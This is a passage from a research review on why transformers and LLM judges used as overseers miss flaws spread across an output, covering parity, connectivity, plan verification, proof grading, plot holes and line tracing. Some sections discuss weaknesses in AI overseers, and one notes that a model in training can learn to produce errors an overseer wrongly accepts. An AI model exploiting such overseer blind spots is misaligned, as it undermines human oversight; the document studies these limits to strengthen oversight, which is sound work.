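*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a more concrete reason. Some trained transformers compute parity using a feed-forward layer that has memorized which totals are odd and which are even. That layer has to approximate a function that switches between two values at every whole number, which requires large weights and sharp bends.

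Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much small random changes to the weights altered the output. The effect rose steadily with string length for parity, but for majority and two other functions it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly rose. They also trained transformers on some of the ten-bit strings, labeled by random functions. The functions the transformers learned had lower average sensitivity than the true ones, meaning that flipping a single bit changed their output less often. An overseer with the same bias would tend to give similar outputs the same verdict, even if only one contained a decisive flaw.

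Written reasoning removes this obstacle. If the model writes the running parity after each bit, each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. With this written reasoning, the fragility stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, on long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely computes a function with many inputs where flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such inputs, so the weights that compute it have zero volume. The same is true of the weights that report the first bit of a string, yet transformers learn that task well in practice. The theorem holds in the limit of long inputs and doesn't give the length at which training starts to fail.

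Average sensitivity also doesn't predict that connectedness is hard to learn, because it is close to zero for that check. A measure of how hard such a check is to learn has to account for the training examples.

### Globality

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose such a measure. The *globality* of a task is the least number of tokens that a model must read together before they reveal anything useful about the answer. The model also gets the histogram, a count of how often each token appears in the whole input. Formally, it is the smallest $k$ for which some set $S$ of $k$ positions satisfies

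$$I(X_S, \hat{P}_X;\, Y) \ge n^{-c}$$

for some constant $c$. Here $X_S$ is the tokens at those positions, $\hat{P}_X$ is the histogram, $Y$ is the answer, and $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when the tokens and histogram reveal nothing about the answer.

Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from random weights can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality stays constant as inputs grow. The idea is that training proceeds by small improvements, so it depends on some simple pattern that already helps a little.

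Like globality, Minsky and Papert's order counts how many parts of an input must be read together. But order requires a weighted sum of tests to be right on every input, while globality requires only a slight advantage over guessing on typical examples and depends on what those examples are.

| Property | Order | Globality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of $n$ random bits | 1 | Lowest possible, because the histogram gives the answer |
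| Parity of all $n$ bits | $n$ | Lowest possible, for the same reason |
| Parity of $k$ particular bits, with $k \le n/2$ | $k$ | $k$ |
| Connectedness | Grows with the size of the picture | Low on typical random networks, high on the examples described next |

The conjecture predicts that transformers can learn the parity of all $n$ bits at least slightly better than chance, because its globality is as low as possible, but Altabaa and colleagues' models couldn't fit it. In practice, low globality doesn't seem to be enough for learning when the answer is very sensitive to changes in the input.

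### The cycle task

Abbe and colleagues designed a connectivity problem with no simple patterns to exploit. A network consists of either two separate loops of $n$ points each or one loop of $2n$ points. The model has to decide whether two marked points, $u$ and $v$, are connected. They lie in different loops if there are two, and opposite each other if there is only one.

The smallest interesting case has two triangles, one through $u$, $a$ and $b$ and the other through $v$, $c$ and $d$. We can list their links in pairs:

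| Pair | Two triangles | One loop of six |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $u$–$a$ and $v$–$c$ | $u$–$c$ and $v$–$a$ |
| 2 | $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$ | $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$ |
| 3 | $b$–$u$ and $d$–$v$ | $b$–$u$ and $d$–$v$ |

Swapping the ends of the first pair joins the triangles into the loop $u$–$c$–$d$–$v$–$a$–$b$. Swapping the second pair as well would split the loop back into two triangles. So $u$ and $v$ are connected exactly when the number of swaps is odd.

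Any two links leave at least one pair unread. Swapping that pair changes the answer without changing the links already read. The swap also matches each network with two loops to an equally likely network with one, so the two links carry no information about the answer. In general there are $n$ pairs, so the same holds for any $n-1$ links. The histogram doesn't help either, because every point has two links in both cases. The globality of the task is therefore at least $n$.

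In experiments with transformers of 10, 25 and 85 million parameters, the training needed grew roughly exponentially with $n$. After 100,000 training steps with 512 new examples each, the smallest model still failed when $n$ was 7 (a network of 14 points) or higher. But on random networks of 24 points and 24 links, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps. Abbe and colleagues found evidence that it used shortcuts, such as how many links the two points have.

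They also proved that training fails on a variant with either three loops or one, under idealized assumptions that include random starting weights. Letting the model write intermediate text doesn't help in this setting if training rewards only the final answer. The theorem doesn't directly apply to language models, which start from pretrained weights.

Showing the model useful intermediate steps helps. When it is trained to write out the links from $u$ one at a time, the globality drops to 3, and a transformer learned this task easily. But a model trained to follow 6 links in networks of 24 points failed when it had to follow 12. Abbe and colleagues fixed this by hiding everything the model had written except its latest step, so that it learned a rule for one step instead of a text of a certain length. With the same method, transformers trained to compute parity on up to 30 bits also worked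 on strings of 50 to 55 bits.

### A shortcut for connectivity

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows how the choice of training graphs determines whether a transformer learns an algorithm or a shortcut. The input is a table $A$ with a 1 for each pair of linked points and for each point paired with itself. The entry of $A^k$ for two points is positive exactly when they are at most $k$ links apart. In the paper's simplified transformer, one attention layer can multiply three copies of its input, so the first layer computes $A^3$, the second computes $A^9$, and $L$ layers reach distance $3^L$.

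This is enough for every network whose *diameter*, the largest distance between two connected points, is at most $3^L$. If the weights are non-negative, $3^L$ is also the limit, since every such model makes a mistake on some network of diameter $3^L + 1$. Trained models came close to this limit. Two-layer models were at least 99% accurate on connected pairs up to 9 links apart, and three-layer models on pairs up to 27 links apart, but both were unreliable beyond those distances.

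The same layers can also compute a shortcut that ignores paths and predicts that two points are connected if both have many links. Ye and colleagues trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on random networks of 20 points, with an 8% chance of a link between each pair. It got the complete table of connections right almost every time on new networks of the same kind, but almost never on networks made of two separate chains of ten points. Two layers should have been enough for those chains, which have diameter 9.

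The difference comes from networks in the training data that are too large for the algorithm. When two connected points are more than $3^L$ links apart, the algorithm misses the connection, and training can reduce the error only by strengthening the shortcut. Disconnected networks weaken the shortcut, because it wrongly joins their separate pieces. Both methods improve early in training because both get the easy pairs right. After that, the shortcut fades if most training networks are within the limit and grows if many connected ones are beyond it.

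Ye and colleagues then removed all networks with diameter above 9 from the training data, and the same two-layer transformer handled the two chains. Keeping a few networks beyond the limit did no harm. Training data that was too easy also caused problems. A one-layer model, whose limit is 3, didn't learn to connect points three links apart if no training network had a diameter above 2.

If this carries over to overseers, adding harder examples to the training data could make an overseer worse, because training on examples it has too few layers to check would reward guessing from surface features. The evidence so far comes from small models that receive a network as a table, whereas language models have to extract the links from text.

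### Learning to verify plans

Checking a plan is closer to what an overseer might do. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, ask whether a transformer trained on short plans can check longer ones. A plan is a list of actions, each with preconditions and effects on the state of the world. The plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal holds at the end.

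Their analysis uses C-RASP, a small programming language for computations that transformers can imitate. A C-RASP program moves information between positions by counting. At position $i$, it can compute

$$C(i) = \#\{\,j \le i : B(j)\,\},$$

the number of positions so far that satisfy some condition $B$, and then add, subtract and compare such counts. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* had already linked such programs to *length generalization*, the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training. But C-RASP assumes a fixed vocabulary, and longer plans often mention new objects.

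Sarrof and colleagues' extension, C\*-RASP, adds a test for whether names match. Suppose the text contains the fact "at ball7 room3" and later the action "pick ball7 room3 gripper1". If the fact ends at position $j$ and the action at position $i$, the program can check that the action refers to the same ball and room by testing

$$c_{i-2} = c_{j-1} \quad\text{and}\quad c_{i-1} = c_j,$$

where $c_i$ is the name at position $i$. It doesn't need to know any particular name, so the test also works for objects that never appeared in training.

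They prove that C\*-RASP programs carry over to longer inputs under idealized training. For each length $n$, the learner chooses the simplest transformer that is right on all inputs up to length $n/2$. The penalty for complexity leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms, and longer examples eventually eliminate each wrong one. From some length on, the chosen transformer is right on all inputs up to length $n$.

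Whether a C\*-RASP program exists depends on the kind of actions:

- *Delete-free* actions never make a fact false. A fact is true if it held at the start or any action has added it, so counting is enough.
- *Well-formed* actions always change every fact listed in their effects. An action can add red to a bag only if red isn't there, and remove it only if it is. Red is in the bag exactly when the initial value plus the number of additions minus the number of removals equals 1.
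- Unrestricted *STRIPS* actions, named after a standard planning language, may have no effect. "Add, add, remove" leaves the bag without red and "add, remove, add" leaves it with red, though both contain two additions and one removal. The checker has to find the last relevant action, and for some domains no C\*-RASP program can do this.
- Actions with *conditional effects* depend on the current state. In the puzzle Lights Out, pressing a light toggles it and its neighbors, so checking the result means computing parity, which is also outside C\*-RASP.

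Hard attention could find the last relevant action at any length, but soft attention with bounded scores spreads too thinly over a long text.

In the experiments, eight-layer transformers were trained on plans of 11 to 100 actions and then classified plans of up to 200 actions as valid or invalid. Half of the training plans were valid. Invalid plans often differed from valid ones in a single action.

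| Domain | Length of test plans | Version | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colors (adding colors to bags and removing them) | 181–200 actions | Well-formed | 99.3% |
| Colors | 181–200 actions | STRIPS | 63.5% |
| Heavy Grippers (a robot moving balls) | 180–199 actions | Well-formed | 98.1% |
| Heavy Grippers | 180–199 actions | Delete-free | 90.1% |
| Lights Out | 101–200 actions | Well-formed | About 100% |
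| Lights Out | 101–200 actions | Conditional effects | About 50% |

On the STRIPS version of Colors, the models were nearly perfect at the plan lengths they trained on but got worse on longer plans. On Lights Out with conditional effects, they never learned the check, doing no better than guessing even on short plans.

The well-formed version of Lights Out describes the same puzzle but has a separate action for pressing each light in each possible state of that light and its neighbors, which makes 512 kinds of action on a five-by-five grid. The plan then records which lights each press turns on and off, so counting works again. A developer may therefore be able to make a model's outputs easier to check by changing the format of its plans. Many planning problems are already well-formed, including 70% of the domains in one track of a 2023 planning competition.

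The theory doesn't fully predict what training finds. The delete-free result falls well short of perfect even though a C\*-RASP program exists, because the guarantee doesn't specify how long the training plans must be. A task without a C-RASP program may still be learnable. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers that could follow chains of lookups on inputs longer than those in training, although C-RASP predicts that this is hard. C-RASP doesn't model how attention can select positions based on the text's content.

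### Reward models that rely on wording

Two overseers can have the same language model, training data and loss and still learn different checks. Razin and colleagues compared the standard reward model with an *implicit* one, which adds up log-probability ratios. On the Hamiltonian cycle task, the implicit model recognized true cycles even though it couldn't generate any, so its weaknesses don't come from having to learn to write correct answers.

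The difference lies in how training on one response affects others. In the standard model, whose reward is $\langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$, a training step on a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ adds a multiple of $h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-}$ to $u$. If we hold the rest of the network fixed, the reward of another response $z$ then changes in proportion to

$$\langle h_{x,y^+} - h_{x,y^-},\; h_{x,z} \rangle.$$

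A paraphrase of $y^+$ with a similar hidden representation gets a similar increase in reward. In the implicit model, the update depends more on the specific tokens, and raising the reward of one response can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or lower it.

Razin and colleagues trained standard and implicit reward models from six language models, using general preference data. The standard models were usually more accurate when the test responses were paraphrased or translated. On maths and code, which were new subjects for both kinds, the implicit models did about as well or better. The implicit models' reliance on wording therefore shows up mainly when familiar content is expressed in a new way.

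### Searches that models imitate without carrying out

With enough written reasoning, a transformer can in principle carry out any efficient check, but it has to learn to write the reasoning correctly. In *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought*, Patel (2026) tried to teach a 30-billion-parameter language model to solve puzzles in which a secret code replaces digits with symbols. A conventional program that tries possible codes and backtracks solved 71% of them. Patel turned the program's steps into written reasoning and fine-tuned the model on it. Accuracy stayed between 1% and 7% across eleven versions of the reasoning, as well as with reinforcement learning and training on the model's own successes.

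The model's arithmetic was right on 97% to 100% of lines, but its decisions to keep or discard a possibility were right only 16% to 57% of the time. In one transcript, it computed that 6 × 4 ends in 4, the target digit, and concluded on the same line that nothing matched. It had learned what an elimination step looks like, but its conclusion didn't depend on the calculation. An overseer trained on written checks could fail in the same way, and its reasoning would look careful to anyone who skimmed it.

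When Patel revealed the code, so that the model could work straight through to the answer, accuracy on the same puzzles rose from 3% to 57%. Revealing half the code barely helped. The winning entry in the competition that supplied the puzzles avoided the search by having its model memorize a 4,205-entry catalog of candidate solutions and check them with written reasoning.

Models can learn some searches. Mirtaheri and colleagues, for example, taught small transformers to search through a network. The difference may be that each move in their task depends on links listed in the input, while in Patel's puzzles a guess about one symbol often can't be tested until several others are in place. Patel also used a fine-tuning method that makes only limited changes to a model, so more extensive training might work better.

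### What high accuracy can hide

Accuracy on test examples is weak evidence that a model has learned the intended check on every input. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) show why in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*. If a transformer in their idealized model performs a check correctly, we can choose any $t$ of its input bits and a pattern for those bits. Adding one attention head and six numbers at each position is then enough to build a transformer that gives a fixed verdict whenever the pattern appears and otherwise behaves like the original. There are $2^t$ patterns, and each gives a different faulty transformer. A test example contains only one of the patterns, so it can expose at most one faulty transformer. Ruling them all out takes at least $2^t$ examples, or about $10^{15}$ for 50 bits.

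Training might never produce such transformers, so Back de Luca and Fountoulakis also examined trained ones. They trained 150 transformers at each of three sizes to decide whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is correct. None made an error on either of two checks, each covering up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. On a larger set of new examples, 1 of the 150 made mistakes with 8-bit numbers, 10 with 10-bit numbers, and 44 with 12-bit numbers.

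The ten faulty 10-bit models made a median of 5 mistakes each on about 3.1 million examples, and no two failed on the same example. A tester would need to sample 3,010,601 examples at random, nearly the whole set, to have a 95% chance of catching all ten. Testing only correct sums and sums with an error in one of the three highest digits was more efficient, but one faulty 12-bit model made no mistakes on those examples. Such rare errors would hardly matter if outputs arrived at random, but a model in training can learn to produce more of them if it is rewarded for outputs that an overseer wrongly accepts.

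The way testers count successes can also hide errors. In *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained transformers restricted so that researchers can convert them into readable code. Their best initial program for addition got 75.1% of output symbols right but only 2.7% of complete answers.

Another of their programs, which reports how often each symbol appears in a list, was right on every example in its test sample. But it answered six when given seven copies of the symbol 4. The code showed that it had counted to seven correctly, but the training data contained no example with that answer, so it couldn't output "seven". Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new models, which were right on all 335,922 possible lists of up to seven items drawn from six symbols. They could test every list only because there were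 so few. Even the 10-bit addition checker has more than two billion possible inputs.

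## Experiments on overseers that miss flaws spread across an output

Language models that judge proofs accept many that experts reject, and models that read images often lose track of a line that people follow easily. Some of the flaws they miss are spread across the output, but few experiments show why they miss them. Most of these models could write out their reasoning before answering, so the limits on what a model can compute in a single pass don't directly explain their mistakes.

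### Telling the causes apart

Suppose a judge accepts a circular document of 400 lemmas. An ordinary program can find loops quickly, so we can rule out the explanation that no efficient check exists. But the judge may have had too few steps of reasoning, never learned to look for loops, or learned to find them only in short documents. Experimenters can separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

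| Change to the test | Result | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Let the judge write more before its verdict | Accuracy rises | It had too few sequential steps |
| Show it only the passages that conflict | It now sees the conflict | It understands the passages but failed to find or compare them |
| Move the passages apart in a text of fixed length | Accuracy falls | Distance makes the check harder |
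| Add text elsewhere, keeping the passages equally far apart | Accuracy falls | Length makes the check harder |
| Train the same architecture on more flaws of this kind | Accuracy rises | The architecture could represent the check, but training hadn't found it |

Tomlinson and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off and on, and found that it was more accurate with reasoning on. A limit on what the model can do in a single pass would explain this result, but so would training that gave it little practice at answering without reasoning.

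A judge that is allowed to reason at length may also stop before it finishes checking. In that case it could represent the check, but training hasn't taught it when the check is worth doing.

### Proofs that judges accept and experts reject

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five language models write proofs for 272 university-level problems. Then 48 experts and seven models graded the same proofs, more than 1,300 in all. The experts passed 67.7%. Of the proofs that the experts failed, GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38.0%, DeepSeek-V3 39.6% and Llama 4 Maverick 74.8%.

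Newer judges also accept invalid proofs. In Kong and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted more than half of the invalid proofs it was shown. Those proofs came from a different collection, so we can't tell from the two studies whether judges have improved.

Some errors in the university proofs were global. The experts took marks off for broken logical dependencies and missing assumptions, while the judges often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. But the experts also penalized false premises, which a reader can find in a single sentence. The overall acceptance rates combine both kinds of error, so they don't show how often a judge misses a flaw in how the parts fit together.

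Two further results suggest that training is at least part of the problem. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max gave slightly higher scores to proofs with denser mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.16, which account for less than 3% of the variation in scores), so these judges seem to have learned to reward proofs that look rigorous. GPT-5.2 Pro didn't have this bias. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro stricter grading instructions, its correlation with the experts' scores barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.67. But the stricter instructions mostly penalized advanced theorems used without derivation, so this result leaves open whether an instruction to look for circularity would help.

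Judges do much better with a correct solution to compare against. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that, given one, the best cheap open-weight judges were statistically no worse than Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at deciding whether a proof passes, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. Earlier work on a version of the same question had found cheap judges about 10% less accurate than the best models. The reference solution probably spares the judge from working out some things itself, such as how the steps should depend on one another, but an overseer checking a new result has no such solution.

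Judges can also come close to experts on easier material. The best judges were nearly as accurate as humans on the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of competition proofs written by language models and graded by people, according to Yang, Tazwar and colleagues (2026) in *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?*. *GTBench* (2026), however, reports mostly moderate agreement between a model judge and human experts on graph theory. On one topic, the experts classified the errors as invented claims, while the judge classified the same answers as using the wrong algorithm. The paper suggests that the judge has trouble with subtle errors of definition in long proofs.

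### Valid steps that don't support the conclusion

An argument can also fail because it never uses a premise it needs. In an example from *LogicGraph* (2026), a model concluded that a system was "controlled" because it was operational and had dispensers. The problem contained a rule that would justify this step, but the model didn't cite it. A formal checker rejected the step, while the language-model judges accepted it.

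The judges made a mistake if the conclusion had to follow from the premises the model cited, but not if it could follow from the problem as a whole, which contains the missing rule. Silently filling such gaps is harmless when the missing rule is true and available, but dangerous when the gap is the flaw. We can't tell from this example how often judges do this, or whether they would still do it if told to use only the cited premises.

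An overseer has to judge both whether each step in a chain of reasoning is correct and whether the steps together prove the conclusion. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested these separately in *Beyond Correctness*. They collected 10,830 chains that ten language models wrote for logic problems, and used a language model to translate each one into formal logic. A theorem prover tested whether each step follows from the problem's premises, then searched the correct steps for a set that proves the conclusion. A chain can pass the first test at every step and still fail the second. It can also reach the right answer by accident, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did in one example where some of its steps had no support and one contradicted the premises.

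The prover's F1 score for judging individual steps, averaged over the possible labels, was more than 42 percentage points higher than that of language models prompted to do the same job. This first test comes before any check of whether the steps fit together, so the gap isn't evidence that the models are especially weak at catching global flaws. The comparison also favors the prover, because the system discarded the translation and tried again if the prover's verdict disagreed with the known answer to the problem, which an overseer wouldn't have in advance.

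Language models can sometimes recognize an error they have just made. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on writing, checking and repairing proofs in a simple formal language. The models often wrote proofs that contained invalid inferences, then rejected the same inferences when they saw them in isolation. The problems and proofs were only a few pages long, well within the models' input limits. So the models could represent the check for those inferences but didn't apply it while writing. An overseer might not have the same weakness, though, because writing a bad step is different from overlooking one in someone else's proof.

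### How reasoning models check their own work

Reasoning models are trained to write at length before they answer, and they check their work as they go. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 1,260 of these texts, called traces, from five open-weight models working on maths, science and debating questions. They used language models to split the traces into about 248,000 steps and label how each step relates to earlier ones.

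The reasoning models checked a recent step 19.1 times per trace on average, and the whole solution 6.1 times. The checks of recent steps were useful. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the share of correct steps rose from 64% to 84%. Checks of the whole solution seem to do much less. Two 2025 studies that Lee and colleagues cite found that most whole-solution checks end by restating the original answer, whether or not it is right.

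The difference in frequency partly reflects the fact that an average trace has almost 200 steps to check but only one solution. Six checks of one solution would be plenty if they were real checks, but most of them just repeat the answer, which is more worrying than the difference in frequency. The models had room to write a long check, so a lack of sequential steps probably doesn't explain this. It seems more likely that they learned the habit in training, because a model that restates an answer that is usually right will usually get rewarded. The traces come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and a model may check its own work differently from how it judges another model's.

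An overseer that mostly checks recent steps can miss the late-surfacing errors that Wang and colleagues tried to trace to their source, and it can also reject good work. In the traces, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model abandoned that line of reasoning. Only 14.4% led to a wrong answer. A scorer that rates each trace by its lowest step score would reject all of these traces if it scored every step correctly. Whether an error matters is a global property because it depends on how the rest of the trace uses that step.

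### Contradictions and plot holes

Stories offer a simple way to plant a global flaw. Arthur Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in different places in different Sherlock Holmes stories, and no reader could notice this from one passage. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) describes a test that uses errors of this kind. A language model picks a fact from the first part of a short story and rewrites only the later parts as if the fact were false, so the story contradicts itself. People then confirm that the contradiction is real.

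The task is to decide whether a story has such an error. The test has 414 stories, half of them edited, and a second set has 200 longer ones. Nine students of English provided the human baseline on 50 of the shorter stories.

| | Shorter stories | Longer stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average length | 731 words | 2,703 words |
| Humans | 76% | No baseline |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76% | 56% |
| o1, medium reasoning effort | 70% | 61% |
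| GPT-4o, with written reasoning | 64% | 56% |
| Program that compares every pair of sentences | 53% | 48% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

On the shorter stories, the best model matched the students. On the longer ones, no model did much better than guessing.

Before any person saw an edited story, the researchers showed it to GPT-4o with the altered lines marked, and kept it only if GPT-4o saw a contradiction at least four times out of five. GPT-4o could therefore recognize these contradictions when the lines were marked. It did far worse without the marks, so much of the difficulty lies in finding the right lines. Some of the lost accuracy comes from false alarms on unedited stories, where models mistook a character's bluff for an inconsistency, for example, or lost count of who was still alive.

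Comparing sentences two at a time doesn't solve the problem. A story of 40 sentences has 1,560 ordered pairs. Even if the program wrongly flags only one pair in a thousand, and these errors are independent, it will flag about 79% of stories with no flaws. For a story four times as long, a false alarm is almost certain. Pairs can also be misleading without their context. For example, "The bridge stood firm" and "there was no bridge" are consistent if a flood destroys the bridge in between.

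More reasoning mostly didn't help. When o3-mini went from under 1,000 tokens of reasoning to over 5,000, its accuracy rose from 55% to 63% on the shorter stories but fell from 53% to 45% on the longer ones. The results for o1 hardly changed with more reasoning effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did improve, from 66% to 73% on the shorter stories. If the models' only problem had been too few sequential steps, thousands more tokens should have helped more. They often settled on one suspected plot hole and kept arguing for it, so the problem looks more like training that hadn't taught them to search well.

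The drop on longer stories could mean that the models had learned to do the check only on short texts, but the two sets of stories also differed in other ways. All the longer stories were fairy tales, while the shorter set also included myths, legends and historical fiction. The lead author alone checked most of the longer ones. Nobody varied the distance between the conflicting lines while keeping the length fixed. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, so we shouldn't use their scores to predict how current judges would do.

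A 2024 study, ContraDoc, had already found a similar effect outside fiction. It added contradictions to real documents, and models of the time often missed them in longer texts, according to *CLASH* (2026), a paper on contradictions in collections of policies.

In stories written by language models, a fact and the passage that contradicts it can be far apart. *Lost in Stories* (2026) found that this gap averaged 31.0% of the story's length for contradictions about geography and 4.7% for confusions of narrative perspective. In a 10,000-word story, those gaps would be 3,100 and 470 words. An overseer that reads 1,000 words at a time could catch a typical slip in perspective, but would never see both halves of a typical contradiction about geography at once.

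### Code that is right in parts

Software often fails because two pieces of code that look correct are based on different assumptions. For example, one file may return a price in cents while another treats it as dollars, and each file could pass a review on its own.

Researchers have tested something similar by asking language models to explain why two programs do the same thing. *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) gives the example of two versions of a program that draws a fractal one pixel at a time. Both use variables $x$ and $y$ that have to return to zero for each new pixel. The original resets them at the end of a pixel, and the faster version resets them at the start of the next one. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged the programs equivalent, but wrongly stated in its explanation that $x$ and $y$ have the same values in both programs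 each time the outer loop repeats. In one run, the original had $(0,0)$ at that point and the faster version had $(5,0)$.

The next step of the explanation correctly described when each program resets its variables, which contradicts the previous step. GPT-6.1 Sol avoided the false claim but left out how the two programs' values relate between pixels, and its argument depends on that relation. Both explanations look plausible, and a reader has to consider several steps together to see what is wrong.

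In one experiment, five models tried to write proofs for 200 pairs of equivalent programs, in a format that software can check. On their first attempt, the weakest model produced an acceptable proof for 36% of the pairs and the strongest for 94%. The software checked each claim about a pair of program fragments and, separately, whether the claims connected to prove the whole programs equivalent. GPT-6 Luna sometimes offered unproved claims as assumptions. Of its first answers in which every such assumption was true, 14.3% still connected the claims incorrectly. Models also made mistakes within individual claims, and when they reviewed their own claims, they accepted 27 of the 411 that the software had refuted.

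With feedback from the checker, the two strongest models produced acceptable proofs more than 97% of the time. So at least for short programs, current models can build arguments that are valid as a whole. The weaker models' failures could come from their size or their training, and this experiment can't separate the two. It also provides little evidence of how well models spot programs that differ, because every pair was equivalent and a model that always answered "equivalent" would have gotten every verdict right.

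Xie and Wang (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?*, found a related weakness when they removed parts of correctness proofs for Rust programs and had ten models fill the gaps in 1,988 tasks. The models often succeeded when most of the surrounding proof remained, but did much worse when even a modest amount of it was missing. They had the most trouble with intermediate steps that connect other parts of the proof and require tracking the program's state. This suggests that the models rely heavily on nearby text, although filling a gap is a different task from noticing one.

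Both experiments use short programs, but a reviewer of a large project first has to work out which two files to compare, just as the reader of a long story has to find the two lines that conflict.

### Following a line

Whether a model can follow a line from one end to the other is a close modern equivalent of Minsky and Papert's question about whether a drawing is all in one piece. Current models that accept images have a vision encoder, a network that divides the image into small patches and turns each into a list of numbers. A language model then processes these lists along with the text.

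In 2025, *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (Berman and Deng) tested vision-language models on tasks that require combining evidence from distant parts of an image. Most models apparently couldn't trace lines at all and relied on rough cues from color and position. The best ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, did better but still far worse than people. Berman and Deng couldn't tell whether those models traced lines inaccurately or used more sophisticated shortcuts.

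*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed most of the complications. In its first task, a model follows one of several wires that never cross or overlap and lists the colored dots along it. The best of six models, Gemini 3 Flash, got 76.7% of the lists right, while GPT-5.4 got 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 12.5%. In between 40% and 54% of the errors, the model started on the right wire and later jumped to one next to it.

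The second task uses a single spiral with eight dots. Hong and colleagues kept the length of the line and the number of dots fixed, and changed only how tightly the line winds:

| | Loosest spirals | Tightest spirals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 8.7% |

A tight spiral takes no more steps to follow than a loose one, so a shortage of sequential steps can't fully explain these drops. Small errors at each dot are enough to produce them. If a model is right about each of eight dots 99.3% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets the full list right roughly 95% of the time. At 82% per dot, it gets the full list right only about 20% of the time.

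Hong and colleagues then looked for the cause in a smaller open-weight model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It followed a line perfectly when the line was alone, 98% of the time with one other line nearby, and 28% with two. They trained linear probes on the vision encoder's activations for the patch containing the current dot. The probes could always identify that dot's color, but their best accuracy at predicting the next dot along the line fell from 57.0% with the line alone to 48.4% with one other line and 36.6% with two. Nearby objects that weren't lines had little effect.

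The information about where the line goes next therefore gets weaker before it reaches the language model. If the encoder loses it completely, written reasoning cannot recover it. However, a linear probe can miss information that the encoder stores in a more complicated form, so the loss may be smaller than it appears.

Common remedies such as doubling the image resolution or giving the models a step-by-step tracing procedure helped little, even when the model had written the procedure itself. Larger vision encoders were no better at indicating the next dot in the two model families tested, whose encoders ranged from 151 to 545 million parameters.

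Extra reasoning gave most models only small gains, but it raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on the tightest spirals by 55.5 percentage points, so that model's encoder must have kept much of the necessary information. GPT-5.4 used almost seven times as many reasoning tokens on tight spirals as on loose ones, and it stopped describing the line from dot to dot and tried to work out the spiral's geometry instead, for example by dividing it into rings. That can work for a spiral but wouldn't help with an irregular tangle of wires.

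None of these remedies involved training the encoders to follow lines, so the experiments can't show whether the encoders fail because their architecture is too weak or because training never taught them the task. Captions and chart labels rarely need to specify which of two close lines continues where, so ordinary training data may do little to make an encoder keep that information.

The same jumps also occurred on more realistic images, namely metro maps and photographs of tangled cables. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing cables of a single color through clutter, tested two commercial systems on recoloring each cable in 40 images. Both often added pieces of cable that didn't exist or omitted parts of real ones.

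### Humanity's First Exam

Newer models do better with simple images, but images still cause most of their mistakes on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute. The questions come in groups of four, with one original and three close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

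The five best models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. The researchers also tested consistency by calculating how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, but they answered each question only once, so there is no human consistency score to compare.

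Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). A language model assigned these causes, and a second model chose the same cause 84% of the time. Some of these errors, such as failing to follow an arrow across a picture, involve global properties, but others, such as failing to recognize a half-hidden key, do not.

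Extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its consistency score rose by 42.4 points on maths and symbol-manipulation questions but by only 3.1 points on vision questions. A shortage of sequential steps could explain the text result but not the vision result. As with the spirals, the trouble with images probably starts before the model begins to reason.

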